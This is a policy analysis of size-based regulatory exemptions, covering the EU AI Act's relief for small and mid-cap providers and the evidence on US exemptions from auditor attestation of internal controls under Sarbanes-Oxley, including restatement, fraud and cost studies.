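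The independence test matters most for the quality management duty. Until 2026, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could meet parts of that duty in a simplified way. Now any SME can, provided it has no partner or linked enterprises, and the Commission must write guidelines on which parts may be simplified. A 40-person company can lose this relief by selling a 30 percent stake to a manufacturer. Small mid-caps have only the general rule that the effort should be proportionate to the provider's size, and they must still be as rigorous as compliance with the Act requires.

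Size limits are already diverging, so a company with 900 employees could soon be a small mid-cap under EU privacy law and a large company under the AI Act. In a separate package on other EU laws, negotiators raised the small mid-cap limits to fewer than 1,000 employees and either €200 million in turnover or a €172 million balance sheet, Agence Europe's *Mid-sized companies* reported. Parliament approved that package in November 2026, but the Council still had to give formal approval, according to the Czech news report *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (První zprávy, 2026). The AI Act is not among the laws listed in the title of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

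### Later dates and help from suppliers

The postponement benefits companies of every size. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027. Lawmakers delayed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Standards translate broad requirements such as "accuracy" into specific tests, and companies without specialist lawyers depend on them most.

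The delay can last much longer for a product that is already on sale. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

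Another amendment helps small companies that build on someone else's technology. A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A supplier that breaks this duty can be fined. This may help a start-up that builds on another firm's model more than a shorter form would, because the start-up needs to examine the model to document its weaknesses.

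### Estimates of the cost

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated the maximum cost to a company at €10,000. It has since acknowledged that several of its estimates may have been too low, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

Much larger figures came from a study for the Commission in the same year by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. It estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) drew on the study to put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years, and the cost to a small company with €10 million in turnover at up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. The €400,000 is almost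 exactly the study's upper estimate for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year. The paper was published by the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, a think tank that technology companies help to fund.

*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who helped write the study, replied that the critics had misread it. The costs applied only to high-risk systems, which the study projected would be a small minority of all AI systems. They also assumed a company that was not already doing any of the required work, whereas many companies routinely test and document their products.

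The reply is convincing about the €31 billion, but it does less to lower the estimate for a start-up, the kind of company least likely to have a quality system already. Setting one up would cost between 10 and 17 percent of yearly revenue for a company with revenue of €2 million, and about 0.2 percent at most for one with €150 million. Most of the cost is per company, so a provider with ten high-risk products spreads it over all ten. If these figures are roughly right, simplified quality management is the most valuable relief an SME gets, and its value depends on guidelines that the Commission has to write.

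ACT, a trade association for app developers, still says that compliance costs hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk product. It attributes the figure to Commission impact assessments but doesn't say which ones. ACT represents small developers, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of its funding came from Apple.

For the amendments, the Commission estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Niestadt's breakdown shows how little of this comes from the new size class:

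| Change in the Commission's proposal | Estimated yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| Later dates for high-risk rules | €68 million to €204 million |
| Extending SME relief to small mid-caps | €2.5 million |

The last item is 0.6 percent of the total. It averages about €66 for each of the 38,000 small mid-caps, though the few that make high-risk systems would save far more. The actual total will probably be lower than the estimate, because the final law kept a softer version of the duty on staff knowledge. The Commission published no estimate of the protection lost, because it considered the amendments technical and did not carry out a separate impact assessment.

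### Small-business groups and their critics

Small businesses got something slightly different from what they asked for. In the Commission's consultation, Niestadt reports, SMEs wanted support tools, guidance and simpler compliance more than changes to the law. SMEunited, which represents small firms and crafts businesses, wanted the high-risk rules to start only once standards and official guidance were available. The Commission had proposed a version of this, with final deadlines in case the standards never came. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, proposed fixed dates instead, and the final law uses the same ones. If the standards are late again, small companies will have to comply without them.

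The European Digital SME Alliance, a group of small technology firms, called the proposal "a step forward" but also wanted public bodies to favour European suppliers. ACT had lobbied for the small mid-cap extension and welcomed it, partly because it expects many of its members to outgrow the SME class before they can afford a large company's compliance staff. It complained that developers working on or with general-purpose models got no similar relief. It also warned that too few organisations are qualified to carry out outside assessments, a shortage that a reduced fee does not solve.

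Consumer and civil-rights groups opposed much of the package. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay, the weaker duty on staff knowledge and the extension of SME relief to small mid-caps. Civil society groups and the EU's data protection authorities focused on a proposal to end registration for some systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring. The proposal covered systems that their providers had judged not to be high-risk because they do only narrow tasks. Without registration, outsiders would have had no easy way to find and question those judgments. Lawmakers kept the registration duty but shortened the entry, which met the main objection while leaving small providers little work to do.

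BEUC's objection to the small mid-cap extension is harder to judge. Headcount is a poor guide to how many people a high-risk system affects, since a company with 300 employees can sell a recruitment tool to thousands of employers. Bradford advises measuring size by whatever the rule's benefit grows with, which here would be the number of applicants the tool screens. But the extension leaves the safety requirements in place, and a shorter form does little harm if it contains the facts an assessor needs. There will be no evidence on whether it does until providers start using the form to comply, in December 2027 at the earliest for most stand-alone systems.

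## Small US listed companies exempted from auditor checks of their controls

In 2004, larger US listed companies had to start paying an auditor for an opinion on their internal controls, while smaller ones did not. Researchers have since counted the errors in both groups, and one team has estimated in money what the exemption saved and what it cost. No regulator can yet make such a comparison between AI developers that owe a safety duty and similar developers that are exempt from it.

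### From deferral to permanent exemption

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had no exception for small companies when Congress passed it in 2002. The exception grew out of the starting dates the SEC set. The SEC required both the management assessment and the auditor attestation from November 2004 for US companies with a public float of at least $75 million, and it planned to include smaller companies from April 2005. According to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013), the SEC then postponed the attestation for smaller companies several times because of concerns about cost and about whether managers and auditors were ready. The last postponement moved the date to June 15, 2010.

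Five weeks after that date, the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, made the exemption permanent. The exemption covered about 5,500 companies, 61 percent of all those listed. Dodd-Frank still required small companies to produce the management assessment, which they had been doing for over two years.

| Financial years ending | Public float of $75 million or more | Public float below $75 million |
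|---|---|---|
| Before November 15, 2004 | Neither duty | Neither duty |
| November 15, 2004 to December 14, 2007 | Management assessment and auditor attestation | Neither duty |
| From December 15, 2007 | Management assessment and auditor attestation | Management assessment only |

Between 2004 and 2007, companies above the line had two duties that companies below it did not, so a study of those years measures the combined effect of both duties. After December 2007, the only difference in duties between the two groups was the auditor's check.

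### Restatements in the two groups

Dodd-Frank also required GAO to study how the exemption affected the quality of small companies' accounts. GAO counted 6,436 restatements by 4,536 companies from 2005 to 2011. On average, exempt companies made up almost 64 percent of the companies that restated and 60 percent of all companies. Those shares imply that an exempt company was a little under 20 percent more likely to restate in a given year than a larger one. Exempt companies restated at a higher rate in every year except 2005.

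A few hundred exempt companies obtained an attestation voluntarily, some probably because they expected the SEC to require one soon. GAO compared their restatement rates with those of the other exempt companies.

| Year | Exempt companies without attestation that restated | Exempt companies with voluntary attestation that restated | Number of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10.3% | 8.8% | 80 |
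| 2006 | 13.0% | 11.7% | 103 |
| 2007 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 160 |
| 2008 | 7.4% | 6.6% | 256 |
| 2009 | 6.6% | 5.5% | 435 |
| 2010 | 7.8% | 4.6% | 350 |
| 2011 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 299 |

The volunteers did better in six of the seven years, but the numbers are small. The 2010 figure represents 16 companies and the 2011 figure 23. The volunteers' results are also a poor guide to how attestation would affect other companies, because companies with good accounts have the least to fear from an auditor checking their controls.

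Audit Analytics, the research firm whose database GAO used, reported a much larger gap in 2009. It looked only at companies whose managers had declared their controls effective in filings from November 2007 to November 2008. Among these, 7.4 percent of companies without an auditor's opinion to back the declaration later restated their accounts, compared with 5.1 percent of those with one, a rate 46 percent higher by the firm's calculation. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, pointed out that the study did not separate trivial corrections from serious ones.

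The gap has been narrow in recent years. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*, published in May 2026, proposes exempting more companies and gives rates of material restatements, which correct a serious error. For the accounts of 2021 to 2023, the average rate was 5.4 percent among the smallest class of companies, which are exempt, 4.8 percent among the mid-sized class, most of which need an attestation, and 1.6 percent among the largest. The first two figures leave out newly listed companies with their own exemption.

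### Errors that nobody finds

None of these gaps measures the effect of the exemption, because exempt companies differ from the rest in other ways that can widen or narrow the gaps. Their small size probably leads to more mistakes under any rule. But many of them have little or no revenue, and so fewer sales to record wrongly, and the SEC notes that such companies tend to restate less often than others.

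Restatement counts also leave out undetected errors. The restatement rate is the share of companies with a serious error in their accounts multiplied by the chance that the error comes to light. An auditor who tests companies' controls should reduce the share with errors by getting them to fix weak procedures, but should also increase the chance of detection by finding mistakes that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Attestation could therefore raise or lower the restatement rate.

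Suppose 20 percent of companies without auditor attestation have a serious error and 40 percent of those errors are detected, so 8 percent of the companies restate. If attestation cuts the share with an error to 12 percent and raises the detection rate to 60 percent, 7.2 percent restate. In this invented case, attestation removes two-fifths of the errors but lowers the restatement rate by only a tenth, because a larger share of the remaining errors is detected. At a detection rate of 70 percent, the restatement rate would rise.

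Something like this may have happened in 2005, the only year in GAO's record when larger companies restated at a higher rate than exempt ones. Auditors had just tested the larger companies' controls for the first time. Industry observers told GAO that the new requirements, together with inspections of audit firms, might have increased the number of restatements in 2005 and 2006.

GAO's other figures do not show how many errors go undetected. Restatements corrected an average of nine quarters of accounts at larger companies and almost six at exempt companies. Exempt companies may catch their errors sooner, or their older errors may never be found. SEC officials told GAO that the groups could differ both in how long errors take to detect and in how likely they are to be detected. In 2011, about 70 percent of restatements at larger companies were of a milder kind that does not usually undermine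 trust in the earlier accounts, compared with 62 percent at exempt companies.

### Comparing similar companies

To avoid comparing companies of different sizes, Peter Iliev studied companies close to the $75 million line in a 2010 article in the *Journal of Finance*. According to the SEC's summary, he found that small companies that had to comply paid significantly more for their audits than exempt companies of similar size, and their shares earned lower returns. Iliev also found that these companies reported their earnings more conservatively, which suggests that the rule improved their accounts somewhat. The lower returns imply that investors thought this improvement was worth less than it cost.

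Iliev's result is strong evidence against the rule as it first applied to small companies, but it does not isolate the effect of the auditor's check. The comparison comes from the rule's early period, when companies below the threshold did not yet have to provide a management assessment either. It also includes the expense of setting up controls for the first time, under an audit standard that regulators replaced with a cheaper one in 2007. Iliev and other researchers also found companies bunching just below the threshold, which weakens the comparison.

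A 2007 study by Ivy Xiying Zhang compared companies by the length of their extensions rather than by which side of the size threshold they fell on. When the SEC announced deferrals, the length of a company's extension depended on the month in which its financial year ended, which has little to do with how well a company is run. Small companies with longer extensions gained 1.3 percent in market value relative to small companies with shorter ones, or roughly $290,000 for the median small company, which was worth $22 million. Among larger companies, with a median value of $509 million, the length of the extension made no significant difference. Investors apparently expected the duty to be a net cost at very small companies and were close to neutral about it at larger ones.

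Evidence from share prices, however, suggests that attestation benefits companies with known problems. A 2009 study by Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues examined companies that had disclosed flaws in their controls and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. The return that investors demanded for holding these companies' shares fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the time of the opinion, which would make it considerably cheaper for the companies to raise money. A company with good controls would gain much less from an auditor's confirmation. The two sets of results are compatible if attestation costs every company something but greatly benefits only a minority.

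Other researchers have tried to measure the quality of accounts in a way that captures problems no one has detected. They look at accruals, the accounting entries that make a company's profit differ from its cash flow, such as a sale for which the customer has not yet paid. They use a statistical model to predict the accruals a company's business would normally produce, and treat the unexplained part, called discretionary accruals, as a sign of manipulation or careless estimates. The measure is imprecise because a company that is growing fast or running into trouble can have unusual accruals for legitimate reasons.

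Holder and colleagues (2013), in *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?*, used accrual measures and a difference-in-differences design to compare how reporting quality changed at exempt and non-exempt companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Quality worsened significantly only at the exempt companies. The result held when they limited the comparison group to smaller non-exempt companies, so the largest corporations did not explain it. They concluded that Congress may have acted too early in making the exemption permanent, though they did not weigh the loss of quality against the cost of attestation.

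This is the most direct evidence that the exemption made accounts worse. But anything else that hurt very small companies more than slightly larger ones after 2002, such as tighter credit, could produce the same pattern. Until the end of 2007, exempt companies also needed neither an auditor check nor a management assessment of their controls, so the lack of a management assessment may explain some of the deterioration.

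### What the auditor adds to a management assessment

Since December 2007 the practical question has been what an outside opinion on the controls adds to a management assessment and an ordinary audit.

In 2011, SEC staff studied companies just above the exempt group, those with a public float of $75 million to $250 million. Dodd-Frank had asked the SEC how to reduce the burden on these companies and whether exempting them would encourage more companies to list in the United States, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The staff recommended keeping the auditor checks for these companies, reporting that auditors' tests had generally led companies to disclose weaknesses that managers had not disclosed before. According to an alert from the Center for Audit Quality (2011), which represents audit firms and so has an interest in the rule, the staff found no specific evidence that the savings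 would justify the loss of investor protection, and the evidence did not suggest that an exemption alone would attract new listings.

One of the staff's reasons was that auditors must look at a company's controls to some degree even in an ordinary audit, so dropping the attestation saves less than its price suggests. But the same fact weakens the case for attestation, because an exempt company's controls still get some scrutiny. The companies in the study had also been obtaining attestations for years and had already paid to set up their controls. It can make sense to keep a duty for companies that have paid its start-up costs without imposing it on companies that haven't, so the staff's conclusion does not show that Congress was wrong to exempt the smaller group.

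Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, used the requirements' staggered starting dates between 2003 and 2008 to compare small companies in their first year of auditor attestation with exempt companies in their first year of management assessment. The share disclosing a material weakness rose substantially in both groups, and by similar amounts. Audit fees more than doubled at companies with a first attestation in 2004 and stayed high, while fees at exempt companies grew by about 10 percent a year. They concluded that a management assessment together with an ordinary audit may be a cost-effective alternative to attestation for small companies.

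Equal increases in disclosure do not prove that managers look as hard as auditors do, because the exempt companies were smaller and probably had more weaknesses to find. If 40 percent of them had a material weakness and 10 percent newly disclosed one, their managers found weaknesses at a quarter of the affected companies. If only 20 percent of the companies whose controls auditors checked had a weakness and 10 percent newly disclosed one, the auditors and managers together found weaknesses at half of the affected companies. The study shows that self-assessment finds real problems at low cost, but not how many problems managers miss.

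A later study, *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* (2017), compared the accounts of exempt companies with those of companies just above the exemption threshold, before and after the exempt group began its management assessments. All the companies had market values below $150 million. The likelihood of a material misstatement and the level of discretionary accruals both fell significantly more at the exempt companies. The paper presents this as support for the management assessment as a cheaper alternative to auditor attestation.

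The design supports the more modest claim that self-assessment helps. Companies above the threshold had owed both duties since 2004 and had presumably made their easiest improvements by 2007, while the exempt companies were only starting. If self-assessment helps, one would expect a larger fall among the exempt companies, which started from a worse position. To show that self-assessment replaces an auditor, the study would need to find that exempt companies' accounts ended up as reliable as those of similar companies with an attestation. The result is also consistent with the deterioration that Holder and colleagues found, if exempt companies' accounts became less reliable while they owed neither duty and recovered once their managers had to report.

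Krishnan, Krishnan and Liang (2020), in *Internal control and financial reporting quality of small firms*, studied only companies small enough to be exempt. They compared companies that voluntarily adopted attestation between 2004 and 2010 with those that never did, following both groups from 2000 as each new duty took effect. The first duty, an early provision of the 2002 act, required top executives to certify their company's reports. The second was the management assessment. Both improved discretionary accruals at most companies, compared with the years before the act. Moving from executive certification to the management assessment improved them further only at companies that never adopted attestation.

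Attestation brought an additional benefit to companies with material weaknesses, and to those that had none but whose accounts had been the poorest before 2002. The benefit lasted for a few years even at companies that later dropped the auditor's check. If that held more widely, an attestation every few years might keep much of the protection at a fraction of the cost. However, the companies in the study chose when to adopt the check, and some may have done so as part of an effort that would have improved their accounts anyway.

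The studies' findings are more consistent than their titles suggest. A management assessment improves small companies' accounts, and an auditor's opinion adds little for most of them. The minority with weak controls do benefit from an auditor's opinion, but they are the least likely to ask for one. Up to about 7 percent of exempt companies obtained one voluntarily between 2005 and 2011, and fewer than 6 percent did so in 2024, by the SEC's estimate. The SEC infers that most exempt companies think an opinion would cost them more than it is worth, but adds that managers may ignore benefits to investors in general and may have personal reasons to avoid scrutiny.

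The SEC's recent data also show that many small companies disclose weak controls year after year without fixing them. In 2024, managers at 39.5 percent of the smallest companies reported that their controls were ineffective, compared with 14.2 percent in the mid-sized class. Among those with records for all four years from 2021 to 2024, 69 percent of the small companies had reported ineffective controls every year, compared with 30 percent of the mid-sized ones. Cost explains part of this, since a company with two bookkeepers cannot easily divide the work so that each checks the other. But disclosure was supposed to put pressure on managers to improve, and it has put little pressure on these companies.

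Most of this research covers the rule's first decade. The SEC warns that auditors have since gained experience, that the standards for ordinary audits now require more attention to controls, and that technology has changed how auditors work. These changes may have reduced both the cost and the benefit of a separate attestation below what the early studies found. Research on a later exemption for low-revenue companies found no decline in reporting quality.

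### The savings and losses in dollars

In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They compared this with $719 million in lower operating performance and a delayed $935 million fall in the companies' market value. Because of how they were made, these estimates do not show that the exemption lost more than four dollars for every dollar it saved.

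Audit fees at companies worth less than $300 million that needed an attestation grew more from 2003 to 2014 than fees at exempt companies, by an average of $73,165 a year. Multiplying that difference by 5,302 gives $388 million. Free Writings (2018), a securities-law blog, describes the 5,302 as exempt firms, but the multiplication works only if the figure counts yearly reports, so that a company present for five years counts five times. There were some 5,500 exempt companies in a single year, so the sample covers a small part of the exempt group, and the totals are useful mainly in comparison with one another.

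Both costs arise at companies that said their controls were effective when they were not. Ge and colleagues estimated that 9.3 percent of the exempt companies that reported effective controls had ineffective ones, and that attestation would have lowered the share to 5.8 percent. The team inferred this misreporting, which nobody had caught, so each dollar figure depends on how accurately they identified these companies. The estimates also imply that an auditor would have prevented only about 38 percent of the misreporting. This percentage corresponds to *r* in the earlier cost formula, the share of failures that a duty prevents.

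A company that admits to a material weakness comes under some pressure to fix it, while one that denies having a weakness can leave it alone. Managers who then work from unreliable figures may order too much stock or invest in the wrong product line. Ge and colleagues studied changes in the later earnings of companies suspected of wrongly denying a weakness, and attributed $719 million of lower operating performance to weaknesses that the companies had not fixed. This is a real loss, because the companies produced less than they could have. But badly managed companies are likely to have both poor controls and poor earnings. To the extent that bad management caused both, an auditor's report would not have prevented the loss.

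The suspected misreporters later lost a total of $935 million in market value, when investors learned what disclosure of the weak controls would have told them earlier. The shares would have fallen sooner if the companies had reported honestly, so the exemption changed who lost money but did not cause the fall. Investors who sold before the news came out received too high a price, and the buyers bore the loss. These gains and losses largely cancel out for shareholders as a whole. There is also a smaller loss, which is hard to measure, from investors putting money into the wrong companies because the shares were overpriced.

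The two costs also overlap. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so part of the $935 million fall is investors' estimate of the same poor performance that the $719 million measures. Adding the two figures would count some of the damage twice and treat a transfer between investors as lost output.

The fairer comparison is between $719 million in lost performance and $388 million in audit fees saved, and the loss is still nearly twice the fees. But companies also spend staff time preparing for an attestation and often hire consultants. The lost performance averages about $136,000 for each of the 5,302 reports, so the exemption comes out ahead if these other expenses exceed about $62,000 a year. That is quite possible for a company that has to document its procedures for an outsider. The study therefore shows that the losses were of the same order as the savings, but not which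 was larger.

Its finding about who gains and who loses is more secure. Every exempt company saves on fees, while the shareholders of a small fraction bear the losses, and they cannot tell beforehand that they hold shares in one of those companies. In 2013 GAO raised a related concern that investors could misunderstand how much checking had been done, because exempt companies did not have to say plainly in their annual reports whether an auditor had checked their controls. GAO recommended that the SEC consider requiring this disclosure, and companies now make it by ticking a box.

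### Fraud

Most of the evidence so far concerns error rather than fraud. A restatement usually means that someone applied an accounting rule wrongly, and GAO found this to be the main cause at both exempt and larger companies. In 88 percent of restatements by exempt companies, and 81 percent of those by larger ones, the correction made the company's finances look worse. Random mistakes would make a company look better only about half the time, so optimism or pressure to meet targets probably played some part. Neither is fraud on its own, because fraud requires an intention to deceive.

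Before 2017, accounting researchers disagreed about whether better controls reduce fraud. Sceptics argued that a dishonest chief executive can override them. Some thought such an executive would want strong controls, to keep subordinates from stealing and to lower the chance of discovery. Donelson, Ege and McInnis examined about 14,000 audit opinions on the controls of large and mid-sized companies, and looked for frauds revealed in the following three years through settled shareholder lawsuits or federal enforcement. Companies with a reported material weakness were 80 to 90 percent more likely to have a fraud revealed than companies in general, according to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule* (2017).

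The study found 127 frauds, and auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of them. In about three-quarters of those 36, the auditors missed a fraud that was already under way. They had instead identified conditions that made fraud possible, most often a company-wide failing such as a generally incompetent accounting department. A flaw confined to one account was a much weaker sign of fraud. Auditors gave no such warning before the other 91 frauds, and most reports of a material weakness were not followed by a fraud case. Prosecutors or plaintiffs named the chief executive in 111 of the 127 cases, which lends some support to the sceptics' point about executives overriding controls.

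Part of the association may also arise because investors and regulators are likely to look harder at a company after its auditor reports a weakness. They may then uncover a fraud that would have stayed hidden at another company.

None of these studies shows that the exemption itself increased fraud. Donelson and colleagues studied only companies that had an attestation, so they could not compare fraud with and without one, and Ege said that their research did not deal with the cost of the rule. The SEC links the exemption to fraud in two steps: losing the auditor's check may weaken controls, and weak controls are associated with more fraud later. Each step has some support, but no one has measured the combined effect at the companies that Congress exempted. In GAO's survey of companies that obtained attestations, an estimated 80 percent thought the process had improved their controls, but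 only 46 percent thought it had improved their ability to prevent and detect fraud. Only a quarter of the companies approached replied.

A rise in fraud among exempt companies would be hard to detect. If fraud came to light at 0.3 percent of 5,500 exempt companies each year, there would be about 16 cases. An increase of a quarter would add four, which is no more than the count would vary by chance from year to year. Studies based on settled lawsuits would probably also miss many of these frauds, because a company worth $20 million has little money for shareholders' lawyers to recover.

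## Newly listed and low-revenue companies: the exemptions of 2012 and 2020

Two more groups of companies have become exempt from auditor attestation since Dodd-Frank. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 exempts newly listed companies, and an SEC rule of 2020 exempts companies with little revenue. Companies in either group can be worth several hundred million dollars, far more than those Congress exempted in 2010. The 2020 rule is the closest precedent for the revenue tests in California's and New York's AI laws, because it exempts companies that may have plenty of money but little revenue.

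### Five years of grace for new companies

The JOBS Act created a category called the emerging growth company for newly listed companies with yearly revenue below a ceiling, originally $1 billion and now $1.235 billion after inflation adjustments. These companies need no attestation for up to five years after listing. A company loses the exemption early if its revenue passes the ceiling, it issues too much debt, or it enters the SEC's top size class, which starts at a public float of $700 million. The revenue ceiling is high enough to include companies that few people would call small, so the exemption depends mainly on how long a company has been listed.

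Even without the act, a company needs an attestation only after it has reported to the SEC for twelve months and filed an annual report, so the act extended a delay of about a year to as many as five. Members of company audit committees told GAO that the extra time helped small companies build their controls. The act also let new companies disclose less about executive pay, provide less financial information when they first sell shares, and adopt some new accounting standards later. Most of the research measures the combined effect of these provisions rather than the effect of the attestation exemption alone.

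Congress wanted to make it easier for young companies to raise money from the public. Dambra and colleagues (2015) found that listings did increase, according to the SEC's summary of their article, but they credited two provisions unrelated to audits. One lets a company submit its plans to the SEC confidentially, and the other lets it gauge professional investors' interest before it starts marketing its shares. A company can then abandon a listing without having shown its finances to competitors. The result suggests that exposure to rivals was keeping some companies from listing, but it provides little evidence about whether audit fees were also doing so.

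GAO says the act's effect on the number of listings is unclear. The SEC counted 6,996 companies filing reports on its domestic forms in 2004 and 5,976 in 2024. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline in listed companies. Other researchers blame larger companies buying small ones, or the growth of private investment funds, and a cheaper audit does not address either cause.

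### What investors charged for knowing less

A company that discloses less may have to sell its shares more cheaply. If it sells them at $20 and they trade at $24 by the end of the first day, its original owners have given up $4 a share. This discount is called underpricing, and investors tend to demand a larger one when they are unsure what a company is worth.

Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017) found more underpricing among companies that listed under the JOBS Act than among comparable companies that had listed earlier with fuller disclosure. The SEC cites their estimate that the attestation exemption saves a company between $100,000 and $759,000 a year, though first-year expenses inflate the upper figure. A company that raised $100 million and saved that much in each of four years would save between $400,000 and about $3 million in total, so extra underpricing of 0.4 to 3 percentage points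 would cancel the saving.

Most eligible companies use the act's relief anyway, and Chaplinsky and colleagues infer that they expect to gain from it. That inference is fairly strong for underpricing, because the owners who choose to list themselves lose money when the shares sell too cheaply. It is weaker for losses that fall on later shareholders, who have no part in the choice.

Barth, Landsman and Taylor (2017) found that emerging growth companies using some of the reduced disclosures had greater underpricing and more volatile share prices after listing. AFREF (2026), a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites the paper in a comment letter. Companies that choose to disclose less may already have been harder to value, so some of the association would probably exist without the exemption. Research reviewed by GAO also found wider gaps between the buying and selling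 prices of these companies' shares, a common sign that traders fear others know more than they do.

But Dambra and Gustafson (2021) found that newly listed companies with JOBS Act relief invested more, and more efficiently, and that most of the difference was in innovative projects. A young company's managers may well have better things to do than prepare for an auditor. This benefit again comes from all the exemptions together, including the lighter disclosure that seems to have made shares harder to value.

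The SEC's figures on serious errors look bad for emerging growth companies. The table gives the share of companies in each class that later made a material restatement of that year's accounts. The two middle columns leave out emerging growth companies.

| Financial year | Emerging growth companies (exempt) | Smallest class (exempt) | Mid-sized class (attestation required) | Largest class (attestation required) |
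|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 2015 | 4.7% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2016 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 2021 | 31.4% | 4.6% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| 2022 | 9.6% | 5.7% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 7.9% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% |

The 2021 figure is an outlier because hundreds of shell companies had listed to buy private businesses, and many of them restated their accounts after SEC staff issued a statement on how to account for a type of security they had sold. In the other five years, emerging growth companies still had the highest rate, but they are also the youngest companies, with new finance departments and accounts that few outsiders have examined before. Most new companies qualify for the exemption, so researchers have few non-exempt ones to compare them with.

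In the two middle columns, the exempt companies in the smallest class restated slightly less often on average than the mid-sized companies from 2014 to 2016, 2.5 percent against 2.7 percent, and slightly more often from 2021 to 2023. This reversal does not show that the 2020 exemption led to more restatements, because that rule moved a large group of companies from the mid-sized class into the smallest one. Each column therefore covers a different set of companies before and after the rule.

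### A revenue test for companies with few sales

A biotechnology company can spend a decade developing a drug before it sells anything. Its five years as an emerging growth company may end while it still has no product, and by then investors may value it at several hundred million dollars. Under the old thresholds, it would then have needed an attestation.

In March 2020 the SEC voted three to one to exempt companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue from having an outside auditor attest to their internal controls. The rule took effect on April 27. Under the SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020), these companies must still maintain internal controls, have their managers assess them, and get an ordinary audit of their accounts. The exemption also requires a public float below $700 million, so a company with no revenue and a float of $5 billion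 still needs an attestation once its emerging growth status ends. The AI laws in California and New York have no comparable limit based on market value.

The SEC argued partly on cost grounds, estimating that an exempt company would save $210,000 a year, much of it in fixed costs (Posner, 2020, *SEC's Carve-Out from SOX 404(b) for Low-Revenue Companies*). That is 2.1 percent of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales and 0.2 percent for one just below the revenue limit. The SEC also observed that the decline in listed companies had been concentrated among small and low-revenue firms, according to Cooley PubCo (2020), a law firm's blog on securities regulation.

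A company with few sales has fewer to record wrongly. Lewis and White (2023) reported that young biotechnology companies restated their accounts less often than earlier companies that had needed an attestation. They attributed this to the younger companies' lack of product revenue and simple accounts.

In terms of the earlier cost formula, the SEC argued that low revenue lowers *p*, the chance of failure, and also makes the fixed cost harder to bear. A revenue test suits this duty unusually well because revenue is one of the main things accountants get wrong. The closest argument for AI is that revenue tracks how many people use a model, but that link is looser.

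The accounting firm EY disputed the SEC's view of these companies. In comments on the proposed rule, quoted in Strategic Finance's *The Undoing of SOX 404(b)*, EY said that companies with little revenue often enter complicated financing and collaboration deals that are hard to account for, and that they tend to have fewer and less experienced people running their controls. EY sells attestations, so it had an interest in the outcome, but both observations are plausible. For example, a drug developer that sells part of the rights to an unfinished product has to decide how much of the payment it has already earned, and it may have a very small finance team.

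A company with weak controls may still have few restatements. Careless procedures for recording sales, for example, do no damage while the company has no sales. They begin to matter if sales grow, but the exemption lasts until revenue reaches $100 million. Companies that grow slowly towards that threshold spend years making sales under controls that no auditor has tested.

In *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements*, Allison Lee, the commissioner who voted against the rule, argued that attestation makes managers more accountable and doubted that dropping it would help companies raise capital. She also objected that the final rule contained substantial new economic analysis on which the public had never had a chance to comment. One chart appeared to show investors reacting positively when low-revenue companies disclosed ineffective controls, which she thought deserved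 "deeper scrutiny". Investors might have feared worse news, but the result could equally be noise, and outside economists might have been able to tell which.

### Companies before and after the 2020 rule

The working paper *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised November 2024) uses difference-in-differences to test the exemption's effects. It compares changes at companies below the $100 million revenue line with changes at companies just above it, which still needed an attestation.

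McCallen and colleagues looked for harm to the exempt companies' controls and accounts. They counted material weaknesses to assess the controls. To assess the accounts, they counted misstatements and measured abnormal accruals, which earlier researchers called discretionary accruals. They found no detectable decline in quality on any of these measures.

Also, few of the companies voluntarily obtained an auditor's attestation. McCallen and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies did not think an attestation was worth the price, though shareholders may see it differently, as with the older exemption.

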